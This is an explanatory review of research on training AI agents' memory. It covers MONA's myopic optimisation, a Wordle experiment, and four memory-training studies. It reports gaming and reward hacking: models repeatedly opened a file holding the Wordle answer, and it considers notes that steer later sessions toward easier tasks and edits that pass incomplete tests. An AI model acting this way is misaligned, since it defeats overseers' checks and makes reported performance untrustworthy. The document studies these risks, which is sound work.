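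The developer decides how much counts as a single step. If a step is a whole session, MONA blocks hacks that depend on a later session but allows any that the agent can complete within one. Smaller steps block more hacks and are easier to judge, but they require more verdicts. The researchers advise choosing the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which may be quite small for very capable systems.

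MONA also gives up good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Suppose an agent could record an odd detail about a user's software that would raise the next session's true value to 0.8. If the overseer sees no use for the detail and forecasts zero, the note scores −0.01 and the agent learns to leave it out. The agent could explain why the detail matters before the overseer decides, but it could also use explanations to argue for a steer, and the researchers warn that explanations make single-step hacks more likely.

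MONA will usually produce lower measured performance than ordinary training, as it did in both language-model tasks. Held-out tests showed that the MONA agent wrote better code, but a developer without such tests would see only the lower score. The 2025 MONA paper did not recommend the method for existing systems unless even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. It suggested trying better monitoring first.

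Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looks useful by itself, and then be able to complete the hack. Other training could also give a model motives to pursue such strategies. The theorem covers neither case because it concerns only what this objective rewards.

Ordinary training does not always find the multi-step strategy either. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried this but then returned to normal bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers had expected ordinary training to find the strategy. They attribute the result mainly to problems with the learning setup and call it inconclusive.

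### Ten games with memory and no training

A memory can also carry a hack from one session to the next when the agent isn't being trained. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten games in a row of Wordle, where a player has a few attempts to guess a five-letter word. Everything from earlier games remained available to the models. They could also browse files, one of which contained the answer, and the researchers counted any reading of that file as a hack.

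GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games. The models often played several games before they first opened the file. Once a model had opened it, it almost always opened it again in later games. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened the file in this setup.

The models were not updated between games, so reward reinforcing a memory write during the experiment cannot have caused the repetition. The system kept the whole record, so the models did not choose what to store either. In one published excerpt of its reasoning, Gemini recalled that a decrypted file had helped in the previous game and considered trying the same approach again.

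Neither stopping credit nor approving notes by forecast would have removed this record. If the system had stored only short notes, an overseer could have refused one that gave the file's location. Training with MONA might also have made the models less likely to open the file, if the steps were small enough for an overseer to judge that action separately. If a whole game were one step, the step would include both finding the answer and using it, and training on the game's score would reinforce them together.

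The experiment does not establish how much memory contributed to the repetition. If a model hacks once in a series, it may already have been more likely to hack in that series, for example because it had paid attention to the files early on. Comparing these results with runs where the record of the first hack was removed before the next game would separate the two explanations. The count may also include some innocent behaviour. The example instructions for Wordle did not forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues accept that a model might open one out of curiosity, although they think the repetition is hard to attribute to chance.

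## Memory-training experiments: what reward through memory buys

When training keeps later reward from reinforcing a note, the agent loses whatever it would have learned from that reward. Several groups have trained agents to write memory for better performance, with no safety aim, and their results help estimate this loss. Their methods differ in what they use to score a note.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains on all the reward the agent earns in the rest of its task. Tang and colleagues train on the results of a frozen reader, and their baseline subtraction leaves the incentive in place. *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for how much a new memory helps the model give the known answer. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) fixes the notes first, then trains only the choice of which one to use.

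| Study | What scores a note | Does later reward reach the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | All later rewards in the task | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | A frozen reader's results on the rest of the document | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues | The gain in the known answer's probability, plus the final reward | Yes, mainly through the final reward |
| Pu and colleagues | A check on the task that produced the note | Only by affecting which notes the system keeps |

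### Reward from the whole task

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, in four environments: shopping, repairing software, answering research questions and building machine-learning models. The agent could create and search files in a folder that lasted for the whole task. When the conversation outgrew the context window, the system prompted the agent to save a short continuation file and then cleared the conversation. The agent itself had to open the file to recover what it had saved.

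The shopping environment, Shop, most resembles a chain of sessions. The agent makes six purchases for one customer, and the environment clears the transcript after each. A later request can depend on something from an earlier session, such as the customer's preferred colour. The first five correct purchases earn a reward of 1/7 each and the last earns 2/7, while a wrong purchase ends the task. Training does not discount later rewards, so a note saved after the first purchase can be credited with up to 6/7 in later reward.

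The table gives success rates on test tasks that the agent had not seen in training. The untrained model used the same memory system.

| | Shop | Software repair | Research questions | Machine learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| Trained | 97.1% | 26.6% | 55.5% | 38.3% | 54.4% |

Better notes account for only part of the 37-point gain, because the same training also improved how the agent shopped, coded and searched. To isolate the effect of the notes, Luo and colleagues paused the trained agent just after the system first cleared its conversation. They then resumed it with its real memory files, blank files, or files from another task in the same environment. Blank files lowered average success by 14.1 points, and the other task's files by 11.5.

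As in the three-note example, such a drop shows that the notes raised reward, but not why they did. The drop may also be smaller than the notes' total effect, since the agent could write new notes after the swap.

In Shop, blank files lowered the score by 29.4 points, while files from another customer's task lowered it by at most 16.7. Some of the notes' value may have come from general guidance on how to proceed, which another customer's notes would also contain. The design that splits memory into project facts and advice would give this guidance no credit, because it replaces the advice when scoring.

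### Leaving memory steps out of the updates

Luo and colleagues also trained a version whose policy updates left out every step that involved a memory file. The agent still wrote and read notes, and the rewards stayed the same, but no reward directly reinforced those steps. Average success was 21.1%, only 3.7 points above the untrained model.

Of the experiments in these four studies, this one comes closest to measuring what is lost when credit stops at the session boundary, but it removes more than that cut would. The cut would still train the agent to open its notes and use them, whereas this version excluded memory reads as well as writes. It also excluded the whole of any step that touched both memory and task files.

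It also blocked immediate feedback on saving. In the software tasks, for example, a failed attempt to save the continuation file carries a 0.1 penalty, and a cut would let that penalty train the attempt. Saving matters most in Shop, where the agent sees the next request only after saving a valid file. An agent that never learns to do this misses the remaining purchases, however useful its notes might have been.

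The loss of 33.3 points is therefore probably larger than the loss from a cut that still trains reading and saving, but the experiment does not show by how much. The other updates could still have changed how the agent wrote notes, because all its behaviour depends on the same weights. Luo and colleagues repeated the full training five times and got an average of 55.3% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, but they did not repeat the version without memory steps.

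Limiting the form of the memory reduced performance less. An agent trained with only the continuation file as memory reached 41.8%, 12.6 points below the agent that could also keep other notes. A developer who wants short notes that an overseer can read might accept that loss, although later reward would still reinforce what the agent writes in the shorter file.

Later reward can also fail to teach an agent to use memory at all. Luo and colleagues gave the same model AgeMem, an existing set of six special-purpose memory tools, and trained it on task reward alone. The agent tried the tools only 53 times in 261,941 responses, and most of those calls had the wrong format, so training had almost nothing to reinforce, as with a rarely tried "steer".

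This agent averaged 25.3%. It reached 38.7% with AgeMem's original training recipe, which also directly rewards use of the tools. That recipe also had a different order of training stages and a different optimisation algorithm, so the direct rewards may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that an agent can learn a habit from a separate score for memory use that it doesn't learn from later reward alone.

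### Reward from a frozen reader

In Tang and colleagues' main experiment, the writer has 8 billion parameters and the frozen reader has 14 billion. The writer rewrites a memory of at most 256 tokens after each 1,024-token chunk of a scientific paper. The reader uses the memory and the current chunk to extract entities, such as methods and datasets, and the relations between them. Human annotations supply the correct answers.

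The F1 score combines the share of extracted items that are correct (precision) with the share of correct items that the reader finds (recall). It runs from 0 to 100.

| Memory for the frozen reader | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| From the untrained writer | 37.8 | 15.5 | 202 |
| From the trained writer | 51.3 | 26.5 | 43 |

The reader did worse with the untrained writer's notes than with no memory. Training the writer raised scores by 13.5 points on entities and 11.0 on relations, and shortened the notes by almost 80% without a length penalty. Stopping later reward from reinforcing memory writes, with no other training signal in its place, would leave the untrained writer's poor notes uncorrected.

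Most of the improvement on relations came from fewer false positives. Precision rose from 10.0% to 20.8%, while recall rose only from 34.0% to 36.8%. The writer seems to have learned to leave out material that led the reader to output false relations.

One of the papers introduces a training method, OHEM, and tests it on the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. The writer recorded that pairing in a note after the first chunk. A later chunk mentioned OHEM and Caffe, the software used to implement it, but not the dataset. The reader correctly linked OHEM to the dataset when it had the note, but reported two false relations involving Caffe when it didn't.

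The trained notes also helped readers that were not used in training. Entity F1 rose by 2.7 to 11.3 points for all six models that Tang and colleagues tested, which came from four model families. The writer had therefore not relied only on a private code that suited one reader. This result, like the one with the frozen model in the loan experiment, does not rule out open steering.

### Training the reader instead

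The benefit of trained notes was much smaller when the reader was also trained. Tang and colleagues trained a single 8-billion-parameter model to both write and read notes, and tested it with and without memory. The table compares this model with a frozen reader of the same size that uses notes from the separately trained writer.

| Reader | Entity F1 without memory | Entity F1 with memory | Relation F1 without memory | Relation F1 with memory |
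|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 34.3 | 44.5 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Trained together with the writer | 44.7 | 44.9 | 17.5 | 20.1 |

On entities, the trained reader did as well without any memory as the frozen reader did with trained notes. On relations, training the reader recovered about 60% of the gain. Since a cut still trains the reader, these results suggest that it could lower the score on this task by much less than the 13.5 points measured with the larger frozen reader.

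The comparison is inconclusive because the trained reader learned alongside a writer that was also improving. If later reward no longer reinforced memory writes, the reader would have to learn with notes from an untrained writer. It might learn to ignore them, which would avoid the harm they did to the frozen reader but would leave the memory useless.

The gains also depended on the kind of document. Tang and colleagues applied the trained writer to website privacy policies without training it further. Entity F1 was 39.2, compared with 38.4 for the untrained writer, and relation F1 was 22.9, compared with 21.3. An agent that does many kinds of work might therefore lose less than the results on scientific papers suggest if later reward stopped reinforcing its memory writes.

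### How the training method changes the measured benefit

Tang and colleagues compared four ways to score a rewrite. As before, F(t, j) is the reader's score on chunk j with the memory from rewrite t, and N is the last chunk.

| Variant | Return for rewrite t |
|---|---|
| Terminal | F1 for the finished document |
| Factual | F(t, t) + F(t+1, t+1) + … + F(N, N) |
| Current target only | [F(t, t) − F(t−1, t)] + … + [F(N, N) − F(N−1, N)] |
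| Full | The factual return minus what the old memory would have earned on the same chunks |

Only the full version consistently beat the no-memory baseline on both entities and relations. The factual version gives the writer the same incentive. Tang and colleagues attribute its weaker result to noisier credit, which mixes the value of a rewrite with the value of information already in memory.

This makes it hard to measure what a cut loses. A developer who compared a cut with the factual version might find little difference because the factual version, being noisy, had failed to learn what later reward can teach. The developer could then wrongly conclude that later reward was unnecessary.

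The current-target version looks like a cut, but it is not one. Each bracket covers one chunk, yet the return adds up the brackets for all later rewrites, and rewrite t can influence them. The first two brackets are

[F(t, t) − F(t−1, t)] + [F(t+1, t+1) − F(t, t+1)]

The memory after rewrite t raises the return through F(t, t) but lowers it through F(t, t+1). Suppose the rewrite records a fact that raises the reader's score on the next chunk from 0.4 to 0.7, and the next rewrite keeps the fact. The second bracket is then 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so it gives no reward for the fact's usefulness on that chunk. The full version would give a reward of 0.3.

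If a note records a fact in a form that the reader cannot use until the next rewrite clarifies it, the second bracket is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the current-target version rewards an obscure note more than a clear one. A real cut at each chunk would keep only the first bracket, so this version's poor result is weak evidence of how such a cut would perform.

The update algorithm also made a large difference. With the full return, the main version compared each score with a running average for the same position in the document. When the researchers instead compared eight attempts at the same document, entity F1 fell from 51.3 to 45.5.

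They also retrained MemAgent, an earlier system that scores rewrites by the result for the whole document. With the shared 14-billion-parameter reader, MemAgent's notes gave an entity F1 of 50.9 and a relation F1 of 24.9, close to the results of their own method. With MemAgent's own trained reader, entity F1 was 49.9 under one training algorithm and 31.7 under another that was closer to MemAgent's original training. Memory-R1 also trains its memory operations on downstream reward. Later reward directly reinforces the notes in these systems, but how much the notes improve depends heavily on how training uses that reward.

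### Comparing the old and new memory on the spot

HiMPO trains agents that answer questions through a series of searches. After each search, the agent rewrites its memory, and it later sees only the question, the memory and the latest step. Yan and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing a note for an error it didn't cause. For example, if a search tool returns false evidence, the final answer may be wrong even though the agent recorded the evidence accurately.

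They therefore score each rewrite by its effect on the model's ability to give the known correct answer. Let S(m) be the average log-probability of the words in that answer when the model has memory m. The local score is

Δ = S(new memory) − S(old memory)

The question and the latest search result stay the same with both memories. If a one-token answer has a probability of 10% with the old memory and 40% with the new one, Δ is ln 4, or about 1.39. Computing Δ does not require the model to take any further steps.

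The local score leaves out the effects a memory has through later actions. A memory that steers the next session toward an easier task gets no local credit unless it also makes the correct answer to the original task more probable. The score still counts the memory's direct effect on the model's answer, much like a check on the memory's content.

It can also miss useful notes. A note that the search tool ignores quotation marks might improve the next ten searches without making the answer more probable now. An accurate copy of good evidence may also gain little, because the latest search result is still in the model's context when it compares the two memories, and the copy becomes valuable only after that result is gone.

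In HiMPO as Yan and colleagues published it, later reward can still reach a note in three ways, despite the local score. The largest is that the final reward trains every token the agent writes, including the memory. If the final answer is correct, training also discards any negative local scores for that run. Finally, a smoothing step passes some of the local credit for later notes back to earlier ones. HiMPO therefore fails the test that later reward must not reach the note.

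Their ablation shows what each part adds to the final reward. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, averaged over three question sets and three training seeds.

| Training signal for notes | 4-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 31.2 | 43.1 |
| Add the local score | 33.5 | 47.3 |
| Also add the hindsight filter | 35.7 | 48.1 |
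| Also discard some negative scores and smooth credit | 37.1 | 49.8 |

The hindsight filter measures how probable a note becomes when the model can see the correct answer. It gives the local score more weight when that score and the hindsight measure both favour the note, or both count against it, relative to other attempts.

The local score improved both models even though the final reward already trained their notes. No row reports a model whose notes were trained on the local score alone, so the results do not show whether it could replace later reward. To find out, a developer would have to remove the final reward from the memory tokens and drop the two stabilising steps in the last row, but still use the final reward to train searches and answers.

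A separate test measured how well HiMPO's credit predicts a note's real effect. In 250 runs with four questions each, the researchers replaced a note with its predecessor and let the agent continue. Replacing the note with the highest credit lowered F1 by 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.011 for a random note and 0.003 for the note with the lowest credit. Notes with higher credit had larger effects on average, but the correlation was only 0.16, so credit would be a noisy training signal by itself.

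HiMPO's overall results also combine the effect of better notes with other improvements. On the Local Wiki Search benchmark, it reached an average F1 of 40.2%, compared with 30.5% for an agent trained without memory, and used about a quarter as many tokens. The F1 gap grew from 6.7 points with two questions per task to 14.1 with ten. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder search benchmark, accuracy rose from 5.9% before reinforcement learning to 10.8%. MemPO, a similar method, reached 7.0%, but HiMPO also searched more often than MemPO, so its notes may not explain the whole difference.

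When Tang and colleagues retrained HiMPO for their extraction task, the common reader scored an entity F1 of 37.7 with its notes and 37.8 with the untrained writer's. They report that repetitive and badly formatted output contributed to HiMPO's low scores. HiMPO was designed for search tasks, so this result is weak evidence against the method in its original setting.

### Training what to read instead of what to write

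COUNTERMEM never changes the language model's weights. It first builds a store of corrections, then trains a small separate network, the selector, to decide when to use them.

The system builds its store from failed actions. Suppose an agent has to find people aged at least 18 in a database and writes the condition "age > 18", which leaves out those who are exactly 18. The system proposes up to four small edits, such as "age >= 18", and runs each from a copy of the same starting state. A checker scores the results. If an edit does better than the original, the system can store both versions, the evidence and the conditions under which the correction applies. Here, the correction would apply only when the request includes the boundary value.

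Once the store is complete, Pu and colleagues freeze it and train the selector on 2,000 decisions. For each new action, the system finds up to three relevant records, and the selector either offers one to the language model or skips memory. The selector is rewarded for completed tasks and penalised for failed attempts, extra checks and using more text. The test tasks are not used to build the store or train the selector, and both stay fixed during testing.

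The researchers added this memory to two common kinds of agent. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and using tools, and Reflexion agents also write reflections on earlier attempts. With gpt-oss-120b, the ReAct agent's average score across mathematics, coding, database queries and logic problems rose from 39.0 to 57.5, and the Reflexion agent's rose from 47.8 to 56.0. Both agents improved on all 12 benchmarks, by 12.6 points on average.

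Checking and storing both mattered, as these gains over the same agents without COUNTERMEM show.

| Version | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Store corrections without checking them | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| Check alternatives but store nothing for later tasks | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Check and store corrections | +18.5 | +8.2 |

These results show that memory can help with later tasks even when no reward is used to train the model that writes it. The signal about the memory's quality comes from the check on the original task. This works well for database queries and program repairs, where software can test an edit in a few seconds. A note about a user's plans or preferences would be harder to check.

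Later results still have some influence on the store, because while building it the system records whether each correction helped on later tasks and uses this when deciding what to keep. With the same limit on the number of records, this rule led to a test score of 65.3, compared with 59.8 for keeping records by similarity and 51.7 for keeping them at random. But the rule also favours corrections that made a larger checked improvement on their original task, so the figures do not isolate the value of later results. Ranking records only by the original check would stop later results from affecting which ones are kept.

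Freezing the store also does not stop the selector from learning to prefer a harmful record. If the store contained all three notes from the earlier example, the selector would receive scores of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for them and learn to choose "steer". For a coding agent, the harmful record could be an edit that passes incomplete tests without fixing the fault. The check would accept the edit, and task reward could then teach the selector to offer it again. Later reward could therefore increase the use of such records, even though it would not teach the system to write them.

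An accurate correction can also do harm when applied to the wrong task. Pu and colleagues tested tasks that looked similar to earlier ones but needed the opposite treatment, such as a request for people strictly older than 18. Using memory made the outcome worse in 11.8% of cases, and in 34.2% when they removed the stored conditions. Requiring every note to include its limits could therefore reduce some of the harm that happens without an incentive.

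The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the trained selector with a fixed one, so the gains could come mostly from the checked records and the rules for finding them rather than from reinforcement learning.

### Accurate scores and short-lived notes

In most of these tasks, a note can do little to mislead the grader. In Shop, only one sequence of purchases is correct, and the environment checks each purchase. The software tasks use hidden tests, the extraction task uses human annotations, and HiMPO trains on questions with known answers. Good results on such tasks therefore measure the benefit of the memory path but provide almost no evidence about its danger.

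The machine-learning tasks are a partial exception. The agent earns 0.05 for the first program that runs and 0.10 for the first validation result it records, in addition to the score for its final submission. With a note to record any result as soon as possible, the agent would earn the second bonus even if the result was useless. The bonuses are small and the agent can earn each only once, so they leave little room for steering.

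The notes are also short-lived. Luo and colleagues limit memory to one task and one user, and leave memory across tasks and users to future work. HiMPO's notes last for one run, and Tang and colleagues' last for one document. COUNTERMEM carries notes between tasks but freezes them before testing. None of these setups lets a trained writer build habits in its memory over weeks, or influence a user who later judges its work.

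None of the four studies compares ordinary training with a version that cuts off the note's reward at the end of the session but still trains later sessions to use the note. Shop would suit that comparison because it already has separate sessions, each with its own reward. A researcher could train one agent as usual, one with the cut, and one with the cut plus an overseer's forecast of each note's usefulness. Repeating all three with a checker that wrongly accepts some easy purchases would measure the danger as well as the benefit. The researcher would have to keep the checker's scores separate from a hidden count of correct purchases, since notes that steer later sessions toward the wrongly accepted purchases would raise the scores and lower the count.
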